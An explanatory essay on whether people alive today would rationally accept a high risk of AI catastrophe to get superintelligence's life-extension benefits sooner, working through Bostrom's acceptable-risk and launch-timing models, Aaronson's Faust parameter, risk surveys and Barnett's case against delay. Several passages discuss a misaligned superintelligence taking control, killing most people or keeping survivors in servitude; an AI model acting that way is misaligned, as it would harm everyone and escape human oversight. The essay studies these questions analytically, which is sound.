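# Whether people alive today would rationally accept a high risk of AI catastrophe to get its benefits sooner

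## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, including science and medicine. Nobody has built it yet. People who want to build it hope it will cure most diseases and halt or reverse ageing, but many of them also worry that it might kill everyone. People alive today might live for centuries if superintelligence goes well, but would die early, along with everyone they know, if it goes badly. If it never arrives, they will still die of the usual causes within a few decades.

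Suppose a woman of forty-five has two options. She can keep the life she would ordinarily have, perhaps another forty years, with the last ten probably worse than the rest. Or she can press a button that either kills everyone now, including her, or gives everyone a very long and healthy life. How high could the chance of death be before she should decide not to press it? Some philosophers and economists hold that, judged by her own interests, it could be very high, far above the risk she would accept from flying. Critics dispute nearly every step in the argument for that answer.

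Pressing the button stands for a launch, the moment when people put superintelligence to full use. A real launch would probably involve years of gradual adoption, but the models in this debate represent it as a single date to simplify the arithmetic. The catastrophe probability, often written as P(doom), is the chance that a launch kills everyone alive.

### Acceptable risk

A person's acceptable risk is the highest catastrophe probability at which she does at least as well by launching as by the alternative. To find it, let V₀ be the value of her remaining life without the launch and V₁ the value of her life after a successful one, with immediate death counting as zero. If the catastrophe probability is p, launching is worth (1 − p) × V₁ to her on average. She does at least as well by launching as long as this is no smaller than V₀, which gives

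acceptable risk = 1 − V₀ / V₁

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition. For example, a patient with 5 years left might be offered an operation that would give her 20 years if it works and kill her immediately if it fails. The highest risk of death she could accept without losing expected years of life is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. At that risk, she has a one-in-four chance of 20 years, which averages out to the 5 years she already has.

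The acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of the two values, and each doubling of the prize halves the gap between that risk and 100%. For someone with 40 years left, a prize of 80 years gives an acceptable risk of 50%, a prize of 800 years gives 95%, and one of 8,000 years gives 99.5%. The acceptable risk therefore depends much more on whether superintelligence would add decades or centuries than on whether it would add centuries or millennia.

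The answer also depends on the alternative. If the patient can wait for a better surgeon, V₀ has to include the prospect of that later, safer operation. If the whole waiting plan is worth 12 years to her on average, her acceptable risk for an operation today drops to 1 − 12/20, or 40%. She could consistently prefer an operation with a 60% risk to never having one, and still refuse it because waiting is better. With AI, the value of waiting depends on safety progress, the percentage by which one more year of work lowers the probability that a launch causes catastrophe. At 10% progress a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and to 16.2% after two.

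### Putting a value on the years

The patient's 5 years are her remaining life expectancy, the average number of further years that a person of her age and health will live. Life expectancy depends on the mortality hazard, the chance that someone alive at the start of a year will die during it. If the hazard stayed constant, life expectancy would be roughly one divided by the hazard, so a hazard of 20% a year would give 5 years and 2.5% would give 40. Real hazards rise steeply through adult life, and a treatment that stopped ageing would keep them at a young adult's level.

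Years also differ in quality. A quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) is one year of life multiplied by a weight for how good that year is, with full health counted as one. If illness makes each of the patient's 5 years half as good as a healthy one, she would lose only 2.5 QALYs. Her acceptable risk for a chance at 20 healthy years then rises to 87.5%.

Time discounting, by contrast, lowers the acceptable risk in her case. It reduces the weight given to a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year the benefit is delayed. At 3%, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. This is separate from the chance of dying before then, which the mortality hazard already covers. Discounting reduces the value of a long life more than that of a short one. With constant hazards, a 3% rate cuts the patient's 5 years to about 4.3 and her 20 years to 12.5, which lowers her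 acceptable risk from 75% to 65%.

All of this so far treats the twentieth year as worth as much as the first. Many people don't feel that way. Bostrom doubts that many would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot, although the two sides average out exactly. Risk aversion over life-years is the name for this pattern: each extra year counts for less the more years one already expects, so sure years beat a gamble with the same average. The usual way to model it is a power utility function, which values x years at

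u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ (gamma) is the curvature parameter. When γ is zero, every year counts the same, and the higher γ is, the faster the value of additional years declines. If we treat the patient's 5 and 20 years as fixed amounts, her acceptable risk becomes 1 − (5/20)^(1 − γ). This is 64% at γ = 0.26, the value Bostrom takes as typical of research in health economics, and 50% at γ = 0.5. As γ approaches 1, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, however long a life she is offered.

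This function is easy to misapply because economists also use it, usually with the same Greek letter, to describe risk aversion over consumption, where each extra dollar adds less the richer a person is. A γ of 1 or 2 is ordinary for consumption, and the economist Charles Jones builds that kind of curvature into his model of AI, growth and extinction. But if γ were 2 for life-years, with death still counting as zero years, no number of extra years could justify any risk of immediate death, which would rule out most surgery. The two curvatures are different quantities, so a person can care little about extra wealth and still care a great deal about living another century.

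The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million. Economists use such figures to compare longer life with higher income.

### Whose lives count

The woman at the button was thinking of her own interests, but someone choosing on behalf of the world has to decide whose interests to count. That decision affects the result more than any choice of γ.

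On the person-affecting view, what matters about an outcome is how it affects people who exist or will exist anyway. Failing to create new people is then no loss. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, whoever they turn out to be. In this debate the first view comes down in practice to the people alive today, for a reason that Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives in a footnote. An action large enough to shape the future also alters who gets conceived, since different sperm will fertilise different eggs. There is then typically no particular future person whom the action makes better or worse off. (Fetuses and fertilised eggs are an exception.)

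*Astronomical Waste* was the first careful treatment of the conflict between speed and safety in these terms. Bostrom starts with a calculation that seems to favour speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of space around our galaxy, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, we lose more than ten trillion potential lives for every second we delay settling it. A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would apparently have to put speeding up technology ahead of almost everything else.

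But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of that time, while extinction loses all of it. Bostrom calculates that reducing the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million. On the impersonal view, then, safety takes priority over speed whenever the two conflict.

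A 10-million-year delay would not help anyone alive today. On the person-affecting view, extinction when Bostrom was writing would have cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives. He calls that a large disaster, though in the same range as world poverty and disease. The calculation changes if some of those people might live long enough for advanced technology to rescue them from ageing, and he thought it unwise to put the chance of that below 1%. They would then have an enormous amount to gain, but they could miss it by dying in a catastrophe or by dying individually while they waited. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has reason to emphasise speed, but must weigh deaths from old age against the risk of catastrophe. This doesn't justify speed at any level of risk, since extinction would also destroy the chance of a long life.

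The paper also makes an early version of the point about the two curvatures. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem to have dramatically higher well-being than many people of much more modest means. He finds it far less clear that extra healthy years must lose their value the way extra money does.

Even if we count only people alive today, we have to decide how to combine their interests. The acceptable risk is very different for a healthy student and a man with advanced heart disease, but a launch affects both at once. One option is to add up everyone's expected gains and losses. Another is prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. This view also requires deciding who is worse off.

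### The Faust parameter

Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The chapter on routes to advanced AI mostly takes the impersonal view, on which faster progress in computer hardware looks bad, but it also remarks that the person-affecting view favours speed. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that present people are at risk of dying within the next century and advanced technology may save them. The guide adds that people who hold the person-affecting view should start to fear catastrophe again once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some particular technology, which corresponds to a higher V₀ in the formula.

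Neither the 2003 argument nor this remark includes a figure for how much risk is too much. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the maximum probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, as far as those have answers. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2%.

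Aaronson's 2% is an acceptable risk where the benefit is knowledge rather than longer life. People would learn what came before the Big Bang, and perhaps why anything exists at all. Under the formula, a 2% acceptable risk implies that V₁ is about 2% larger than V₀, so the answers would add about 2% to the value of everything at stake. Someone could hold that view and still accept a much higher risk for several extra centuries of health. We can therefore infer little from Aaronson's figure about the woman at the button, beyond how one thoughtful person felt about a related trade.

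Many readers mistook it for a forecast. Aaronson pointed out the mistake in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), but then, confusingly, gave a forecast that was also about 2%, for the chance that the race to build generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) would play a central causal role in human extinction. He gave a similar or perhaps higher chance that it would play such a role in saving humanity. He later joked, in *On being wrong about AI*, that he had reached the forecast by taking the geometric mean of what two sets of friends might consider sane, about 50% and about 0.1%, so that both could sneer at him equally.

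One of Aaronson's two numbers is the highest risk of AI catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the benefits, and the other is his guess at the actual risk. A launch is worth it to a person only if their guess at the risk is no higher than the most they would accept.

### How likely is catastrophe?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.) Fortune (2026) reported that his personal estimate was a greater than 10% chance within the next decade. The typical AI researcher has given a lower figure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in a 2023 survey, the 1,321 researchers who answered one version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The gap suggests that a minority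 gave very high estimates. Individual researchers' estimates vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at under 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

These figures are judgements, because there is no record of past launches from which to count failures. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* made the same point about Hubinger's figure, which was also not a company forecast. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

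The figures also estimate different things. The survey asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People could survive disempowerment, so the survey's numbers could be too high for a catastrophe that kills everyone. Hubinger's figure could be too low for the risk from a launch, because it covers a fixed ten years in which there may be no launch. If there were a 50% chance of a launch within the decade, and all the danger came from launching, a 10% chance of extinction over the decade would mean a 20% chance for each launch. The woman at the button would need to compare that 20% with her acceptable risk.

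## The argument that superintelligence soon would lengthen present lives

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom estimates the other side of that comparison, starting with the deaths that happen anyway. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or some 62 million a year. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on superintelligence, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

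Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in six chambers takes a 17% risk of death, and if he survives, he returns to the life he had before (V₁ = V₀), so his acceptable risk is zero. Bostrom thinks his comparison with risky surgery fits better. In his example, a patient with advanced heart disease might live several more months without a bypass operation, with a small daily risk of death that adds up. The operation carries far more risk in a single day, but unlike the roulette player, she stands to gain from taking it.

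Bostrom thinks the possible gains from superintelligence are large enough to outweigh even a fairly high risk of disaster. The mathematician Olle Häggström notes in *Full speed ahead* that Bostrom still thinks it could well cause extinction, and that he does not side with the people who would be happy for AI to replace us.

A heart patient chooses her own operation, though, and nobody else dies if it fails. When Bostrom posted the paper on the online forum LessWrong, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the analysis ignores the patient's preferences, as if a utilitarian planner were scheduling the surgery. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can work out how each choice would affect people's interests without deciding who should choose. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but consent is a large part of why we let surgeons take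 big risks. We wouldn't let a hospital operate on a whole town without the residents' consent, even if the average resident stood to gain years of life.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, launching superintelligence today or never launching it. It leaves out waiting for a safer launch, which changes the answer a good deal. He assumes that without superintelligence the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). This estimate is rough, since people who reach 30 have survived childhood and can expect to live somewhat past 73. But using 45 years would lower the final answer by only about a third of a percentage point.

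He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of such people die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At a constant 0.07%, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years, though about half of people would die before reaching 1,000.

By the formula for acceptable risk, a launch then raises life expectancy at any catastrophe probability below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. To allow for quality of life as well, Bostrom gives each year a weight of q₀ before the launch and q₁ after it, and writes m₀ and m₁ for the mortality hazards. The formula becomes

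acceptable risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

He also tries a much smaller prize, where superintelligence adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing itself turns out to be too hard to treat. These are the highest risks at which a launch would still add to quality-adjusted life expectancy:

| Years left after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
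| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The result in the bottom row depends heavily on quality of life. On the usual QALY scale, a year in full health counts as one, so no cure could make a healthy person's year twice as good. Doubling its quality would take other gains, such as wealth, free time or new mental abilities. Without them, a gain of 20 years justifies a risk of one in three, which is still very high.

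Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young adults, and because he sets aside stranger possibilities such as copying minds onto computers. Other assumptions in the model are optimistic, especially that the treatment arrives immediately and reaches everyone.

An earlier model, in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), similarly found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Binder concluded that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk. For example, someone willing to accept a risk of up to 97% would not launch AGI at 98%, but might do so once a new technique had cut the risk to 96%.

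### What the 97% means

The 97% figure means only that, under the model's assumptions, a launch raises life expectancy at any risk of killing everyone up to that level. It does not account for, among other things, the possibility that added years lose value as they accumulate. Bostrom rejected reading the model as a recommendation to launch at a 97% risk, writing on the forum that it would be "highly misleading" to call such a risk acceptable. However, his own table of these figures is headed "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes that reading more understandable.

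For the heart patient, who has six months to live, a 97.1% risk would be roughly like an operation that kills 97 of every 100 patients. The other three live another seventeen and a half years on average. The operation would slightly raise her life expectancy, but plenty of patients would refuse it.

Bostrom also seems to have softened his main claim. In the PDF on his website, he wrote that once we count benefits as well as risks, it "becomes clear" that our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. In the forum text, he wrote that it "becomes plausible". Both texts are labelled version 1.0, so the order of the two wordings is an inference. The weaker wording suits the argument better, because the model assumes that superintelligence would bring 1,400 years of life and cannot establish that assumption.

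A sharper objection builds on a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom says that P(doom) could also stand for the expected share of people who die in a launch. One reader asked him to imagine a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and would give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. Most people would find this plan monstrous, but the model treats it as equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies.

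Bostrom replied that we might have reasons to judge deliberately killing a random group differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. He added that the reader's plan would leave people with extremely unequal lives, which matters to egalitarians. The point about inequality does distinguish the two cases, but the appeal to allowing progress is weaker, because launching a superintelligence is also a deliberate act. A company that launched one while believing the risk to be 97% could hardly claim that it had only allowed technology to progress.

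### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI who favours faster development, welcomed the paper and would go further. He argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress, and reminds the forum's readers that those people include their own parents.

Barnett also argues that the enormous future populations in *Astronomical Waste* should not outweigh present lives. He points out that housing experts still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years, so nobody can claim to know what an AI policy will do over billions of years. He also thinks Bostrom's argument fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could end complex life on Earth, whereas AI systems that killed us might build their own civilisation. People disagree about whether that civilisation would be worth anything. If it would be, Barnett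 argues, the loss falls mainly on the eight billion people who die, and we should weigh it against the billions of lives that AI might save.

Barnett thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. Counting deaths leads to the same conclusions. At the current rate, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, while cutting the risk by ten points would save 800 million on average. About 620 million would die over a decade (Barnett says nearly a billion), while a one-point cut would save only 80 million. A delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.8 points per year, assuming that an immediate launch would save everyone who would otherwise die during the wait.

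Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. In an earlier post he gave below 15% as an example of a low risk, and said that delay would be rational for someone who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. His position is more cautious than Bostrom's launch-now-or-never model, which still favours launching at a 50% risk.

He also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer, he says, because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This record is less reassuring if a single AI failure could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

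Barnett argued that delay does *harm*, because if someone blocks a cure and he then dies of cancer, they have harmed him, even if they call it a forgone benefit. An opponent replied that people sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer, but nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before she would have found the cure. Barnett answered that a ban on AI research is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head, because the government would be stopping people who want to help.

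The opponent agreed that the surgeon's patient is harmed but denied that force explains the harm, since a surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation also harms the patient. He argued that forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but not everyone who might have used her discoveries. He later conceded that dying harms the person who dies, but blamed the disease rather than the regulator. He thought the word "harm" placed an unfair burden on supporters of regulation, because we demand stronger reasons for a policy that hurts people than for one that fails to help them. Barnett thought these distinctions were beside the point, since the deaths are bad and we should try to prevent them.

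In a calculation of expected years, a death counts the same whatever its cause. The distinction between harming people and failing to save them matters only to someone who thinks harming is worse. That person has an even stronger objection to a risky launch, because if superintelligence killed everyone, its developers would have harmed people rather than failed to save them.

### Outcomes missing from the model

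The launch-now-or-never model allows only three outcomes: people carry on as they are, everyone gets 1,400 years of life, or everyone dies. Some of Bostrom's readers called the 1,400 years arbitrary, mostly because they thought a successful launch would bring far more. He agreed that the number was somewhat arbitrary. He wanted to show that life expectancy rises even at quite high risk, because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply the opposite.

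An estimate higher than 1,400 years could only move the acceptable risk from 97% towards 100%. An overestimate matters more, because superintelligence might go well in other ways and still fail to stop ageing. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill us has only a 10% chance of bringing 1,400 years, and otherwise leaves us with our usual 40. Our average after a safe launch is then 176 years, and the acceptable risk drops to 77%. If the chance is 1%, the acceptable risk is still 25%, so the argument supports taking a substantial risk even if the medical benefit is very doubtful.

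Unequal access is harder to deal with. One commenter on the forum listed ways the rich, or the citizens of a few countries, might keep the treatment to themselves. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires received it, as the commenter imagined, average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify a risk of roughly 1 in 80,000.

The average can mislead in less extreme cases. If a tenth of humanity gets the treatment, the average is again 176 years and the acceptable risk is again 77%. But if people know in advance who will get it, nine out of ten would gain no years of life and should refuse any risk unless superintelligence improves their lives in some other way. Bostrom acknowledges that the countries and individuals behind a successful launch might benefit more than others, but says the question is outside his paper's scope.

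A misaligned superintelligence, meaning one that did not share our goals, might take control without killing everyone. This seems at first to help Bostrom's argument. Given this possibility, he concludes that the highest tolerable chance of a misaligned superintelligence could be above 97%, and plausibly as high as 100%. Median forecasts of extinction are around 5%, but researchers give higher probabilities to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. For this reason, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of rivalry between states, uses 15% as the risk of catastrophe.

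The 100% figure depends on how the survivors live. If a misaligned superintelligence spared 3% of people and gave each of them 1,400 years, average life expectancy would be slightly higher than it is now. But if the survivors had their ordinary 40 years, launching a superintelligence that was certain to be misaligned would break even only if it killed nobody. It is hard to see why an AI willing to kill most of humanity would provide excellent medical care for the rest.

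*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) stresses that even a disaster that killed billions would not cause extinction if some humans survived. On the impersonal view, the difference could matter enormously, because the survivors might rebuild. It matters much less to the people alive today, because if 99% of them die, each has only a 1% chance of surviving.

Survival could also be worse than death. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argued that Bostrom had neglected this possibility, and that it was a typical result of nearly getting alignment right. Powerful people might align AI to themselves and rule everyone else forever, with large numbers of people in inescapable servitude. Another commenter replied that servitude would have no economic purpose once machines did every job better. Cousin_it answered that rulers have often wanted to feel dominant whether or not they profited, citing kings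 who made their subjects call them "Your Majesty".

Others were less gloomy. One imagined an AI company's chief executive as a god-emperor whose subjects live forever in luxury, brainwashed into gratitude, and thought this was arguably much better than a world with death and suffering. We can't settle this by looking at past tyrants, because none had such complete power and all died.

Bostrom restricts his paper to what he calls mundane considerations, and one of his defenders suggested that fates worse than death belong with the exotic considerations he sets aside. But another commenter pointed out that people already suffer such fates. Medicine that could keep a body young for centuries could also keep a prisoner alive that long. *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a separate forum post about the paper, gives an example that is easy to imagine, a permanent and total victory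 for one's ideological enemies.

Suppose the bad life also lasts 1,400 years, and each year of it is bad enough to cancel out one good year. A 5% chance of that outcome lowers the acceptable risk of death from 97% to 87%. If each bad year cancels out ten good ones, the same 5% chance lowers it to 42%, and a 9% chance rules out launching altogether. Raising the 1,400 years to a million would barely increase the acceptable risk, because the bad lives would get longer too.

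The published forecasts are little help in estimating that probability. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year*, reports that Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave perhaps a 20% chance that within a year problems with misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally. That 20% covers death, enslavement and collateral damage, and Christiano did not say how much of it belonged to each.

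## How long present people should wait for safer AI

The heart patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, provided her disease doesn't kill her first. The launch-now-or-never model doesn't include the option of waiting. In his next model, Bostrom lets people choose when to launch superintelligence, and calculates which date would give those now alive the most years of life on average.

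### The launch threshold

The model keeps the same two constant mortality hazards, m₀ (2.5% a year, or 40 years of life) before a launch and m₁ (about 0.07%, or 1,400 years) after a successful one. The catastrophe probability starts at p₀ and falls with safety progress. Bostrom converts the yearly rate of progress, g, into a continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g), so that a launch after t years has a catastrophe probability of

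p(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt)

At 10% safety progress a year, r is about 0.105. The chance that a person is still alive after t years of waiting is e^(−m₀t), so with a launch at time t the average person has this many years left:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving until launch, times the chance that the launch goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

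On the best date, a little more waiting would cost exactly as much as it gains. Suppose the catastrophe probability is now p. If people wait another year, each of them has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − p) × 1,400 years they could have expected from it. In return, safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by roughly r × p, which is worth r × p × 1,400 years, and they also live through the year of waiting itself. The two sides balance when

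m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁ = r × p / m₁ + 1

Multiplying through by m₁ and solving for p gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If the probability of catastrophe is already at or below p*, people alive today do best to launch at once. If it is higher, they do best to wait until it falls to p*. This takes ln(p₀ / p*) / r years, where p₀ is the starting probability and r is the annual rate at which it declines exponentially.

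If the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk falls to 18.6% (0.0243 / 0.1304). At 20%, waiting another year would gain about 30.5 expected years of life and lose about 28, so it is only slightly better than launching immediately. The risk reaches 18.6% after about eight months, when launching becomes the better choice.

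Those eight months raise average life expectancy only slightly, from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. Waiting five years would lower it to about 1,094, a loss of just over 2%, and the risk at launch would be under 12%. One of Bostrom's readers rebuilt the model and found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years, so a fairly mild preference for caution can move the model's precise launch date by a decade.

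This table gives the threshold for several rates of safety progress, and the best wait for several starting risks.

| Safety progress per year | Launch threshold | Wait from 5% risk | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
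| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The figure of 31.4 years corrects a misprint in the paper, which repeats the 14.3 years it gives for a risk of 80%. The reader who rebuilt the model spotted the error.

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favour an early launch. If safety work removes 90% of the risk every year, the risk falls from 50% to 1% in under two years, and there is no point in waiting longer. If it removes almost none, waiting mostly means that more people die of old age before a launch that is nearly as dangerous. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. With no progress, waiting achieves nothing, so the risk above which people should never launch is 97.1%, the same as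 in the launch-now-or-never model.

### Too many early deaths

Most of these waits are probably too short because the model greatly overstates how many people will die in the next few years, and those are the deaths that matter when deciding whether to wait that long. Its constant death rate of 2.5% a year means that about 200 million of the eight billion people alive today would die in the next year. The real number is about 62 million, or just under 0.8%. The model gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it has too few people dying later, when today's young people will be old.

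Using the real death rate in the worked example's formula lowers the threshold from 18.6% to about 6%. The wait grows from eight months to about ten years, even allowing for the rise in the death rate as people alive today age. Barnett's break-even figure, a cut in risk of about 0.8 percentage points per year of delay, gives a similar result. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress reduces it by 10% of its value each year, the first year of waiting cuts it by 2 points, well above break-even.

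The argument still gives a threshold, and that threshold is still high if progress is slow enough. But the impression that people should wait months rather than years at a 20% risk comes largely from a simplifying assumption about mortality.

### Discounting and a better life

Time discounting lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch offers much more than the value of the decades that a failed one would destroy. With a discount rate of ρ (rho), the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + ρ). In the worked example, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% and extends the wait from eight months to 2.6 years.

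Discounting has its largest effect where safety isn't improving. A 3% discount rate lowers the highest risk at which launching is worthwhile from 97% to 44%, so someone who discounts at that rate and faces a fixed risk of 50% should never launch. Some of the waits in Bostrom's discounted table are so long that they also amount to never launching. At an initial risk of 95% and safety progress of 0.1% a year, the best wait is 784 years, by which time everyone alive today would be dead.

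A better life after the launch has the opposite effect and shortens the wait. If each year after the launch is twice as good as a year now, and people still discount at 3%, the threshold in the worked example rises to 24.7%, so they should launch immediately at a risk of 20%. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait drops from 11.3 years to 6.7. Even if life after the launch were infinitely better, the threshold at 10% progress would be only about 34%, because above that risk, waiting gives people a better chance of reaching that life than launching immediately does.

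Discounting can even shorten the best wait if life after AI is good enough. With a starting risk of 50%, 10% safety progress and a doubling in quality of life, the best wait is about 9.2 years without discounting and 6.7 years with a 3% discount rate. An impatient person cares less about the distant centuries but also dislikes spending extra years in the worse life before AI. When Bostrom also adds mild risk aversion over life-years, the 6.7-year wait rises to 8.4 years.

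### Binder's version

Binder's 2021 model addresses a different concern, whether humanity survives, but produces nearly the same formula. In this model, the danger in waiting is that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or some other disaster will wipe everyone out before superintelligence can prevent it. Bostrom describes this as a trade-off between the "state" risk of remaining in a vulnerable position and the "transition" risk of getting out of it.

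If a successful launch permanently removes the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, b, the best time to launch is when the catastrophe probability has fallen to b / (b + r), where r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. This is Bostrom's threshold with m₁ set to zero and b in place of m₀. If safety work cuts the catastrophe probability by 10% a year and the background risk is 0.1% a year, humanity should launch when the catastrophe probability is just under 1%. A government that thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year would launch at 8.7%. With the 2.5% mortality hazard that Bostrom uses for individuals, the threshold is 19%.

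The threshold is therefore about twenty times higher when the goal is the survival of people alive today rather than the survival of humanity. Both thresholds are valid. They differ because people die of old age even if humanity survives, so individuals lose much more by waiting.

The two models also differ at very high risks. In Binder's model, launching at some point is always better than never launching, because a permanent background risk will eventually kill everyone unless AI offers an escape. People in Bostrom's model still live another 40 years if they never launch, so they should never launch if the risk is 99% and there is no safety progress.

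### Pausing once the system exists

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, and there is no reason to think safety work would go at the same pace before and after someone has built it. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause before launch. He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence.

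During Phase 1, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can run the advanced system itself under restrictions, look for ways it fails, and use its abilities to speed up their research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns as they use up the easier ideas. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months and by 25% over the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

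Suppose AGI is available now and launching it would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. Work on the real system cuts the risk to 14% after 3.6 months and to 10.5% after another year. Over the next five years, the risk would fall by only 5% of its remaining level each year, reaching 8%. The best plan is to launch after 1.3 years. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. The same few lengths recur because people gain most by launching at the end of a period of faster progress, before a slower one begins.

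If AGI is still years away, the justified pauses are mostly shorter, because safety work will remove some of the risk in the meantime. If AGI is 20 years away and safety work cuts the risk by 5% a year, a risk of 20% today would justify a pause of only 3.6 months.

Bostrom then asks what people should do if they could also make AGI arrive sooner. In many cases the best plan is to speed up its arrival, because a year of safety work achieves more once the system exists. Suppose AGI would normally arrive in ten years, the initial risk of catastrophe is 50%, and safety improves by 5% a year until then. The best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch it.

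At the model's rates, that launch would carry a risk of about 26%. If people let the ten years pass first and then paused for the same 1.3 years, the risk would be about 16%. Waiting would therefore cut the risk by ten percentage points. At the break-even figure of 0.8 points a year, it needs to cut the risk by only eight, so waiting is better than skipping the ten years. Skipping them is still the better option in the model, partly because its death rate is inflated and partly because someone who discounts the future wants the benefits early.

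Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": develop AI quickly, but slow down in the final stages, when a mistake is most likely to be disastrous. One commenter compared this to driving at a cliff as fast as possible and pulling the handbrake just before the edge.

### Testing before a launch

In a further version, people no longer know exactly how dangerous the system is. The true risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. Each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a safety test, revise their estimate based on whether the system passes, and decide whether to launch or keep working. Because the best time to launch depends on the test results, the solution is a policy for responding to them rather than a single date.

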